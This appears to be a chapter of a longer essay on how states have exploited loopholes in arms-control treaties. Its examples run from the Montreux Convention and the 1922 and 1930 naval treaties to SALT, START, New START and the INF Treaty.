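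Naval experts compared how much of the ship served its aircraft with how much served other weapons, and concluded that it was a carrier despite its label. Knight (1977), in *The Kiev and the Turkish Straits*, cites one press report that the ship had no aircraft on board that day and another that it had 25 to 30 warplanes and about as many helicopters. But the definition depends on a ship's design, so the ship could have been a carrier even with no aircraft on board.

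Captain Serkov, a Soviet writer, argued more broadly that any ship of a Black Sea state could pass. The articles never mention aircraft carriers, perhaps by accident, because the drafters copied the definitions from another treaty. Froman thinks the omission may have been deliberate, since in 1936 Britain had eleven carriers, Japan had six and the Soviet Union had none. Miller and Hine call the ban on carriers implicit, but the text seems clearer than that. Article 10 allows listed classes of smaller ship through the Straits and admits other warships only under the special rules for capital ships and submarines. A carrier belongs to none of these groups. Froman concludes that the Kiev's passage violated the convention, and the text better supports his argument.

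Turkey had little reason to enforce the text so strictly. According to The Christian Science Monitor, its legal argument rested on the ship's formal classification. Miller and Hine add political reasons. The Soviet Union would never have agreed to keep its largest warships in the Black Sea, so strict enforcement would have left Turkey with either a confrontation with a powerful neighbor or a conference to rewrite the convention. Such a conference could have reopened every other question, including Turkey's own control of the straits. A carrier leaving the Black Sea also did not threaten the coast there.

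Other governments had their own reasons to stay quiet. The Soviet Union avoided the word "carrier" because an amendment conference might have opened the Black Sea to more foreign warships. The United States disliked restrictions on passage in principle, and objecting would have meant arguing for one. It also valued Turkey as an ally. The Western allies were disappointed but did not contest the passage. As with Korea's "civil police", the label held because no government with the power to challenge it wanted to do so.

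The next Soviet carrier, the 65,000-ton Tbilisi, stretched the definition further. After a Soviet admiral called it an aircraft carrier in an interview, Pravda retracted the term in November 1989 and called the ship an "aircraft carrying heavy cruiser" instead. Miller and Hine advised NATO to accept whatever Turkey decided. The ship, renamed Admiral Kuznetsov, passed through the straits in December 1991.

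Turkey has been stricter about numerical limits. *Managing Montreux* (de Waal, 2026) describes how Turkey stopped two US Navy hospital ships during the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, citing the tonnage limits. A tonnage ceiling leaves a government less room for interpretation than the word "primarily" does. Politics probably mattered as well, because admitting large American ships would have angered Russia.

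### The closure since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and called the invasion a military operation. Three days later, Turkey's foreign minister rejected that description and said that it was officially a state of war, in remarks quoted by FPRI's *The Significance of the Turkish Straits to the Russian Navy* (2022). The wording mattered legally because Article 19 bars the warships of warring states when Turkey is neutral. Turkey announced restrictions on February 28, and Russia could not avoid them by relabelling the war, because Turkey applied the rule.

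Article 19 makes an exception for warships separated from their bases, allowing them to return. Turkish officials estimate that up to thirty Russian ships outside the Black Sea could have used it. The convention does not define a base or set out how to determine which base a ship belongs to, so a navy might try to bring in reinforcements by assigning them to a Black Sea port. Turkey dealt with this through two verbal agreements that a Turkish official called "Montreux Plus". Russia agreed not to bring its ships back, and NATO states from outside the region agreed not to send theirs in, although the convention still allowed those states to do so within the usual limits. Turkey also refused a specific Russian request to send in four warships.

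De Waal considers the absence of those ships a significant factor in Ukraine's defense of Odesa, its main port. Russia may have had other reasons to comply, since ships that returned might have been unable to leave again and would have been targets for Ukraine. The closure did not decide the war at sea by itself. Ukraine had no comparable fleet but heavily damaged Russia's with maritime drones, and a rule on warships in transit does not stop a state from using drones it already has in the Black Sea.

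The closure also keeps out ships that would make the sea safer. Britain gave Ukraine two minehunters in 2023, when hundreds of mines were endangering shipping. Turkey refused them passage in January 2024 because they were a belligerent's warships. They stayed in Portsmouth, where two more from Belgium and the Netherlands later joined them. The ban makes no exceptions based on a ship's purpose. An exception for minehunters would be sensible, but Turkey would then have had to judge other claims about what a ship was for, and Russia could have accused it of breaking the deal's neutral terms.

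Military cargo on civilian ships is a harder problem. Russia reportedly used civilian roll-on, roll-off vessels to carry weapons through the Straits. Yörük Işık, who tracks ships from Istanbul, called this an "open violation" and assumed that Turkey knew and chose to ignore it. He told de Waal in May 2026 that he had not seen it for a year. Whether it was a violation depends more on the ships than on the weapons, because a merchant ship may carry any cargo, including arms. But under the annex, a naval vessel normally employed on fleet duties or as a troop transport is an auxiliary, and Article 19 bars a belligerent's auxiliaries along with its other warships. To enforce this, Turkey would need to know who really controlled a ship and what work it usually did. The convention lets Turkey stop merchant ships for health checks but gives it no general right to search them for weapons.

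### Why the convention has lasted

The convention was ninety years old in July 2026. Its initial term was twenty years, after which any party could end it with two years' notice. No party has done so or used the procedure for amending it. Joseph Stalin demanded its replacement at the end of the Second World War, but the allies could not agree on a new regime, and his pressure helped push Turkey into NATO in 1952.

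The convention has lasted in large part because Turkey controls the straits and has a strong interest in keeping that control. Turkey, unlike the commission in Laos, does not need the consent of the states it inspects, and it can physically stop a ship. It can also veto changes to the tonnage limits, because the required three-quarters majority must include Turkey. The other parties also benefit in ways they would be reluctant to risk. Russia gets a sea with few foreign warships, and the maritime powers get free passage for trade and limited access for their navies. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes the convention's success to this balance.

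A skeptic could reply that the convention has lasted because Turkey gave way whenever enforcement would have had serious consequences, as it did with the Kiev. Geography may also largely explain why American carriers stayed out of the Black Sea. Keith Allen, an analyst whom Miller and Hine quote, pointed out that the carriers did not cruise off Russia's Arctic coast either, although no treaty kept them away. The convention may therefore have prevented few American deployments during the Cold War. Miller and Hine expected it to become irrelevant as soon as NATO and the Warsaw Pact went to war. That was plausible for a war in which Turkey would have fought, but since 2022 the convention has restricted a major naval power during a large war in which Turkey has stayed neutral.

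The arrangement depends on Turkey continuing to see its interests the same way. In 2011 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, announced a canal west of Istanbul that would bypass the Bosporus and let Turkey charge tolls. Later, 104 retired admirals warned in an open letter that the canal would undermine the convention. The government has put the canal on hold, mainly because of the cost, but has not abandoned it.

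## Limits on ship size and guns: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The Montreux drafters took their definitions of warships from a series of naval treaties that began in Washington in 1922 and dealt mainly with battleships. Michael Krepon's essay *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) calls battleships the strategic forces of their day, because they could carry a country's power across oceans.

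After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for new fleets that they could barely afford. When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made cuts of their own. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy on February 6, 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these limits:

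| | Total tonnage allowed | Largest ship (tons) | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | US and Britain 525,000 each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | US and Britain 135,000 each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | 27,000, or 33,000 for two ships | 8 inches |
| Other warships | No limit | 10,000 | 8 inches |

A capital ship was any new warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun above 8 inches. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships and had thinner armor. Carriers had a gun limit so that nobody could build a battleship with a flight deck and call it a carrier, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. Cruisers came under the last row of the table. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build.

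### What a ship weighs

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. A large ship's displacement falls by thousands of tons as it burns fuel, so the negotiators had to agree on what to count. According to Naval Gazing, the United States objected to including a fraction of the fuel, water and ammunition. American ships needed enough fuel to cross the Pacific, and if that fuel had counted, they would have had to give up guns or armor to carry it.

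The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its full crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare water for its boilers. Designers could add range without using up their allowance. The American cruiser Pensacola weighed 9,100 tons by this measure and 11,512 tons fully loaded. The carrier Lexington could take on 6,688 tons of oil, but about 1,300 tons of it had to stay in the port tanks to balance the guns and superstructure to starboard. That oil served as ballast but didn't count toward standard displacement, as iron ballast would have.

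The definition also made cheating hard to spot, because no ship goes to sea with a full crew and empty fuel tanks. Governments had to tell one another the length, width and depth in the water of each new capital ship and carrier. Outsiders could estimate length and width from a photograph, but the depth depended on the load. The extra weight of a ship that floats deeper than its owner admits is

extra weight in tons = area of the hull at the waterline × extra depth ÷ 35

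with the measurements in feet, since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. A large cruiser might be 650 feet long and 67 feet wide, with an area of about 30,000 square feet once its tapering ends are taken into account. Each extra foot of depth then adds about 860 tons. A navy could hide 2,500 tons in less than three feet of water, while anyone on the quay could count the guns.

### Cruisers built to the limit

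Hughes told the conference that the treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in the competition of naval armaments". But the navies soon began competing in cruisers built to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on GlobalSecurity, these limits roughly matched Britain's existing Hawkins class. They were set at the top of the existing range and became the normal size for a new cruiser.

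The missing cap on numbers helps to explain why. A navy with a fixed total of battleship tonnage had to choose between bigger ships and more ships. Only cost forced that choice with cruisers, and a smaller cruiser risked meeting a larger one. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used this gap to make up for their smaller allowance of capital ships. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who judged that the conference ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament of one important class of ship". He also quotes Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, who writes that Japan meant its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

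This substitution was legal, but some of the ships broke the treaty. The Pensacola carried ten 8-inch guns and was 900 tons under the limit. Japan's four Myōkō-class cruisers, built from 1924, also had ten guns of about that size, but they displaced some 11,600 tons, 16% more than the treaty allowed.

### A carrier too small to count and two too large

The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft. A carrier below that size did not count toward a navy's total. In November 1929 Japan started building one, the Ryūjō, with a planned displacement of about 7,900 tons.

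The exemption lasted less than a year after that. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 (text at NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) redefined a carrier as any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Japan had accepted a poor design for the Ryūjō to get around the old limit, but the ship was still under construction and now counted against Japan's 81,000 tons. To fit more aircraft, the Japanese navy added a second hangar on top of the first, doubling the number the ship could store to 48. This made the narrow hull dangerously top-heavy, and the ship was back in the yard within about a year of entering service. By 1936, after repairs and alterations, it displaced about 10,400 tons.

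The Lexington and its sister ship, the Saratoga, had the opposite problem. They were unfinished battlecruisers that the United States would otherwise have had to scrap. Article IX let each country convert two such hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American designers expected these two to reach nearly 36,000. Engines of half the power would have saved the excess weight but made the ships about 7 knots slower.

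The navy got another 3,000 tons from a clause on rebuilding old ships, which let governments add that much weight to "existing tonnage" for protection against air and submarine attack. The drafters apparently had mid-life refits in mind, and the clause refers to "retained" ships, a word that fits poorly with two ships that had never been to sea. The United States applied it to the original construction anyway. No other signatory challenged this, so the reading stood, as Turkey's reading of the Kiev's label did later. It would be hard to call this a violation, but it was a generous interpretation by a government that had helped to write the text.

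### The London repair and the Mogami

The London treaty also closed the cruiser gap for the three largest navies. (France and Italy did not join that part.) It split cruisers by the size of their guns and capped the total tonnage of each group:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships |
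| Light cruisers (guns up to 6.1 inches) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The new dividing line created a new loophole, because a "light" cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons, as much as a heavy one. Only its guns made it light, and a shipyard could replace those with larger ones. Japan also had a reason to build light cruisers, since it was allowed 70% of the American tonnage in that category and only 60% in heavy cruisers.

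In 1931 Japan laid down the first of four Mogami-class cruisers, each with five triple turrets of 6.1-inch guns, exactly the permitted caliber. The designers made it possible to replace these later with twin 8-inch turrets, and the navy did so from 1939. Japan was by then no longer bound by any naval treaty, so the rearming broke no rule. The design had not broken one either, because no clause banned preparing a light cruiser to become a heavy one, although the 1922 treaty did ban peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, beyond stiffening their decks for 6-inch guns.

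Japan declared a weight of 8,500 tons for each ship, although the design came to 9,500 and the finished ships displaced about 11,000. When Britain's chief naval designer heard the public figure in 1935, he said, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying." Japan had understated the weight, but it had also built the ships lightly, using welding and aluminum, and welds in the hull cracked during gunnery trials. Only two of the four ships were complete when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Their declared weights understated Japan's tonnage by about 5,000 tons, or 5% of its allowance for light cruisers.

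Navies also designed ships around other limits in the London treaty. The treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan put so much armament on small torpedo boats that one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in March 1934. Japan also built two seaplane tenders that it could easily convert into aircraft carriers, and it converted both during the Second World War.

### Eleven-inch guns on 10,000 tons

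Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. The Treaty of Versailles let it replace its old battleships with ships of no more than 10,000 tons but set no limit on the caliber of their guns. An Allied naval commission did have the power to regulate their armament. The Allies assumed that Germany could build only slow ships for coastal defense within that weight.

German engineers did much better by welding more than 90% of the hull, which saved 15% of its weight compared with riveting, and by using diesel engines, which also saved weight. The three ships of the Deutschland class, the first authorized in 1928, had six 11-inch guns and a design speed of 26 knots. They could outgun any cruiser that kept to the Washington limits and outrun most battleships. These were the "pocket battleships" that the Montreux rules later kept out of the Black Sea.

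Germany offered to stop work on the first ship if the other powers admitted it to the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to Versailles. The legal limit stayed in place, and Germany built the ships anyway. Their guns exploited a loophole, but all three ships violated the 10,000-ton limit, and the last, the Admiral Graf Spee, exceeded it by almost a quarter.

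| Ships | Limit per ship (tons) | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington, Saratoga | 33,000 | 33,000, plus 3,000 for protection | 36,000 | Loophole, on a generous reading |
| Myōkō class | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 11,600 | Violation on weight |
| Ryūjō | None below 10,000 until 1930 | about 7,900 | about 7,900; 10,400 by 1936 | Loophole, closed in 1930 |
| Mogami class | 10,000 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | Loophole on guns, violation on weight |
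| Deutschland class | 10,000 (Versailles) | 10,000 | 10,600 to 12,340 | Loophole on guns, violation on weight |

All the violations involved weight, which outsiders could not easily measure. The navies followed the rules on guns, which outsiders could see, but looked for loopholes in those rules.

### What the limits achieved

The 1922 treaty limited battleships as intended. According to Arms Control Wonk, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Between the signing and the end of 1936, the three navies started only two new battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty. The London treaty extended the pause in battleship building by five years and removed nine more old ships from service as battleships, though each country could keep one, partly disarmed, for training.

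This pause, or "naval holiday", was real for capital ships, the ships it covered. Krepon calls it a fiction because the competition moved to cruisers and submarines, but that seems too harsh. Japan's entire heavy cruiser allowance in 1930 was about a quarter of the capital ship tonnage it had given up, so even if all those cruisers were substitutes for capital ships, Japan still ended up with far less tonnage.

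Even without inspectors, no country hid a whole battleship during the treaty years. Japan and Germany hid only part of the weight of ships that everyone knew about.

The treaty's savings are harder to estimate. Scharre and Lamberth note that avoiding a costly naval race was a main reason for signing it. But even without the treaty, some of the scrapped ships would probably never have been finished. Costlow quotes Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, as saying that there was "no chance" of building the fleet he had planned. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume no great war for ten years, and the US Congress was cutting budgets too. The treaty made these cuts safer because each government knew its rivals were also making them.

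### Loopholes or politics

Japan left the Washington treaty openly and lawfully, by giving notice on December 29, 1934. The treaty therefore expired two years later, at the same time as most of the London treaty. The limits still constrained Japan's navy despite the loopholes, or it would have had little reason to leave.

Japan's grievance was mostly about rank. It had wanted 70% of American strength in capital ships and got 60%. On the day Japan accepted this ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior officer, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Katō Tomosaburō thought the ratio favored Japan, because without a treaty the United States could build far more. His argument was sound, but in the following years the officers who resented the ratio gained influence. The London treaty was especially controversial in Japan.

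*Sunken Treaties* (Goldman, 1994) distinguishes between arms control that combines limits on forces with a settlement of the underlying political conflict and arms control that sets only technical limits. The Washington conference came close to the first, because it also produced agreements on China and on consultation in the Pacific, and its naval treaty froze fortifications on many Pacific islands. The London treaty mostly limited gun calibers and tonnages. Its rules on cruisers and carriers were better drafted than Washington's, but it did nothing about the dispute over China, and Japan invaded Manchuria the year after signing it.

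Critics also blame the treaties for leaving the United States and Britain unprepared in 1941. Costlow argues that Congress held back money for new ships because it expected further agreements to scrap them, and he quotes the historian John Maurer, who calls the attempt to prolong the treaty system in the 1930s a "serious strategic blunder". But in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach even the permitted strength until 1942, so the treaty limits cannot have been what kept its navy small. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London, blamed Congress and the president, with the public behind them. The hope of further treaties may have given Congress an excuse not to fund ships, but the Depression had already given it one. Costlow's own first lesson, that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided, also supports Stimson's view.

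Other writers judge the treaties more favorably. Hoffman (1991), in *Naval Arms Control Wins*, calls them largely beneficial for the United States. The naval historian John Jordan, whose work StrategyPage's *Book Review* discusses, does not think the Washington treaty was a disaster for any of its parties.

A third treaty, signed in London in 1936, was meant to close the pocket battleship gap. The text at the National Library of New Zealand bars new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, or with main guns under 10 inches, until 1943. It also lowers the maximum size of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but only if all the Washington powers agreed by April 1, 1937. Japan had walked out of the conference in January 1936. A list of trial exhibits at Cultural Japan records that Japan refused the 14-inch limit on March 27, 1937, and in February 1938 refused to tell Britain, the United States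 and France what it was building.

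## Limits on missile launchers: from SALT I to New START

Fifty years after the Washington naval treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. After the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty restricting missile defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Most writers call the Interim Agreement SALT I.

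The Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles or warheads. A launcher is the underground silo that holds an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or the tube that holds a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and the two governments relied on these photographs instead of inspectors to check compliance (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022). In the agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them (text in NTI, *SALT I Interim Agreement*).

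Satellite images could not show what was inside a missile. In testimony quoted in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977), Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that a country could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the missile's outside shape. Inspectors would have to look inside the missile's nose or X-ray it at close range before anyone could switch the warheads. Scoville doubted that either government would allow this.

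The two sides therefore froze what they could count. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these ceilings:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

To go above its starting number of submarine tubes, a country had to dismantle an equal number of old launchers.

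The United States accepted lower numbers because it had no plans to build more silos, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing notes, argues that the freeze stopped a Soviet lead from growing, but acknowledges that the Soviets may not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway.

The agreement had several obvious gaps. It did not cover bombers or ban ICBMs on mobile launchers. The American delegation had wanted such a ban but gave it up to get the agreement signed. It said only that deploying mobile missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The limits also did not apply to America's allies, so the Soviet delegation worried that the allies might build more missile submarines and claimed a right to match any increase. The Americans rejected this claim.

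### More warheads on each missile

The most important gap was that both sides could still put more warheads on each missile. A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV) is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small stage releases the warheads one at a time, changing course between releases. The United States put its first MIRVs into service in 1970. The Interim Agreement did not mention them, and it expressly allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles.

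As a result, the number of launchers stopped being a good guide to the number of warheads:

| Year | US launchers and bombers | US warheads | Soviet launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,260 | 4,000 | 1,748 | 2,000 |
| 1972 | 2,165 | 5,500 | 2,167 | 2,500 |
| 1975 | 2,142 | 8,500 | 2,537 | 2,500 |
| 1979 | 2,283 | 9,000 | 2,504 | 5,000 |

The launcher figures up to 1975 are totals from Potter's table. Those for 1979 come from data the two governments exchanged, and the American total includes bombers in storage. The warhead figures include bomber weapons and are US Defense Department estimates from the time, rounded to the nearest 500.

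American warheads more than doubled while launchers hardly changed. The United States installed the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, in 550 of its 1,054 silos. This raised the number of warheads in the silos from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding any silos. The Soviet Union was several years behind. It first added launchers by finishing silos it had started and building submarines. Its warheads doubled only when its own MIRVs entered service.

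In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at Vladivostok on the outline of a new treaty. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with MIRVs on up to 1,320 of them. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, objected that this still allowed almost unlimited growth in warheads. They calculated that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985. The actual number was more than 6,000 by the mid-1980s.

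Strategists worried that MIRVs gave an advantage to whoever attacked first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 500 of the enemy's missiles and has none left. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 and keep 333 in reserve.

Potter thought this reasoning exaggerated the danger because it left out submarines. By 1975 each side had 31% of its launchers at sea, where an attacker could not easily find them, and MIRVs on those submarines increased the number of warheads that would survive an attack. On this view, the loophole mattered mostly for land-based missiles. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, agreed that a Soviet first strike was extremely unlikely, but he worried that an apparent Soviet advantage could tempt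 Soviet leaders to take risks in a crisis.

### The undefined heavy missile

A larger missile can carry more warheads, so the United States also tried to limit size. Article II of the Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it did not define either word because the Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition. On the day of signing, the American delegation stated that it would consider any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one to be heavy. The Soviet Union had not agreed to this and was not bound by it.

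The two sides did agree that neither would enlarge its silos by more than 10–15% of their "present dimensions". This was also imprecise, because a silo has both a diameter and a depth. Its volume depends on the square of the diameter, so the difference is large:

- A 15% increase in diameter alone raises the volume by 32%, since 1.15² = 1.32.
- A 15% increase in both diameter and depth raises it by 52%, since 1.15³ = 1.52.

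The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which could carry more than three times the weight and had up to six warheads. Soviet engineers fitted the SS-19 within the limit on silo dimensions by making better use of the space in existing silos. A list of Soviet "violations and circumventions" in the CIA's archive puts the SS-19 first among those of the Interim Agreement. The SS-19 was a circumvention, or loophole, because the Soviet Union had openly rejected the definition that would have made it a violation.

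### The repairs in SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed a second treaty, SALT II, in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The text is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. It gave both countries the same ceilings, brought bombers into the total and limited MIRVs by category:

| What counted | Limit |
|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
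| MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

SALT II classified missiles by how their type had been tested, because satellites and radar could observe flight tests and nobody then had to look inside a deployed missile. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one. If a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher. The treaty also counted every ICBM silo near the Soviet towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk as MIRVed, because silos there looked alike whichever missile they held.

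These rules deliberately overcounted. The SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had all flown both with one warhead and with several, and even the single-warhead versions counted toward the MIRV limit. This removed most of the advantage of secretly adding warheads to them.

The treaty also capped the warheads on each existing type of missile at the highest number already tested. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads, and submarine missiles could have up to fourteen. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry differed by more than 5% from those of existing missiles, or if it had a different number of stages or type of fuel.

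The limits were still loose. A country could have had 13,520 warheads on MIRVed missiles alone if it had filled its allowance with 820 ICBMs of ten warheads each and 380 submarine missiles of fourteen each. But there was now a maximum, which SALT I had not set.

An airplane built like a heavy bomber was left out of the count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months to add such features to 31 tankers based on a bomber design. This test was stricter than the Montreux rule for aircraft carriers, because a new name or a stated purpose was not enough. For existing bombers, though, any externally visible difference was enough to distinguish those with long-range cruise missiles from those without.

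SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signing, which an attached statement identified as the SS-19. This definition stopped either side from building a larger missile in the light category, but it left the SS-19, which had exposed the problem, in that category. The drafters also replaced the limit on silo dimensions with a 32% limit on increases in volume, which is how much the volume grows when a silo is made 15% wider at the same depth.

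In Article XII, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". This addressed the old Soviet worry about America's allies and, in principle, every other loophole. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a November 1975 draft in the Ford Library, shows that the American side had considered postponing the subject. The final clause did not define circumvention or give anyone the power to decide whether it had happened, so it probably added little beyond a basis for complaints.

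SALT II banned systems for the "rapid reload" of ICBM launchers but did not define "rapid". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, the United States informally took it to mean less than 24 hours. Gas pushed the Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 out of their silos before their engines ignited, so the silos suffered less damage and crews could reuse them. The Senate Intelligence Committee predicted in 1979 that the Soviet Union would exploit the treaty's ambiguities as far as it could.

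Neither country ratified SALT II. Both nevertheless kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Counting warheads by type, then by inspection

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. It took the type rule further by counting a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. Each SS-18, for example, counted as ten warheads, and a party generally could not lower its total by loading fewer.

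For new missiles, the number was at least the highest number that the country had tested on that type. This left an opening for a government that tested a large missile with one warhead and planned to add more in a crisis. The START text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organization, includes a formula to prevent this. For a new missile with a single warhead, or one that reused an existing multiple-warhead design for its front end, the count was at least

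40% of the weight the missile can carry ÷ weight of its lightest tested warhead

rounded down. A missile that could carry 1,050 kilograms and had a lightest warhead of 100 kilograms would give 4.2, so it would count as at least four warheads even if it carried one. This comes close to a capability-based limit, because it measures what the missile could do.

Fixed counts also produced strange results. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), the empty silos of retired US Peacekeeper missiles still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that the navy had converted to other uses, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

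New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, replaced most of these assumptions with counting. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. A silo counted as deployed only if it held a missile, and each missile counted as the number of warheads actually on it. Each missile had a unique identification number, and the parties notified each other whenever they put a missile into a launcher or took one out.

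Inspectors could now make the check that Scoville had thought politically impossible. They chose a deployed missile at short notice and counted the objects on its front end without needing to X-ray it. The host could cover the objects to protect the design. The count became possible because the two governments had grown used to inspections since the late 1980s and had a procedure that revealed little beyond the number of warheads.

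Bombers were different. START had counted most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads each, although a B-52 can carry up to twenty such missiles. New START counted every nuclear bomber as one. Suppose a country has 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers:

| | Missile warheads | Bomber weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the treaty | 1,490 | 60 | 1,550 |
| With 20 cruise missiles on each bomber | 1,490 | 1,200 | 2,690 |

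The country would comply exactly while being able to deliver 74% more weapons than the limit suggests. The United States could not have done quite this, since some of its bombers carried fewer weapons and it had fewer than 1,200 nuclear cruise missiles. But the example shows why published totals can mislead. In September 2015, for instance, the US government reported 1,538 warheads on 762 missiles and bombers, a total that *United States nuclear forces, 2016* (2016) describes as "attributed". (The limit of 700 did not apply until 2018.)

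The negotiators had reasons for this rule. Bombers take hours to reach a target, and their crews can turn back, so they are less useful for a surprise attack. Bombers also did not carry nuclear weapons from day to day, as Albertson (2022) notes in *Closing the Gap*, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would have found none. Counting each bomber as one weapon therefore overstated its normal load and greatly understated what it would carry in a war.

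Christopher Ford (2010), in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, raised two other objections. The treaty limited launchers and the missiles in them, but not spare missiles, so Russia could legally keep extra missiles to reload its mobile launchers during a war. The treaty also defined a mobile launcher as one on a "self-propelled" vehicle. The definition might not cover a launcher on a railroad car, because the car needs a locomotive to move it.

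Ford was probably right about spare missiles, although the treaty's identification numbers at least let each side track them. The argument about trains is weaker, because the treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher covered any device that could hold and fire an ICBM, and the US Senate recorded its understanding that rail launchers would count. Russia deployed no rail launchers while the treaty was in force, so nobody had to settle the question.

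### A ban on one range of missile

The INF Treaty avoided the problem of counting warheads by banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. These missiles made up only a small fraction of the two arsenals, as Albertson points out, but they had caused particular alarm in Europe.

The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so both countries could keep cruise missiles of the same range at sea and in the air. The exemption also complicated testing, because a country could test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land.

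In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. US intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, as if it were for use at sea or in the air, and then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. If so, Russia had developed a banned missile by combining two kinds of test that could each look legal. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister, but observers could not tell from the canister how far the missile could fly.

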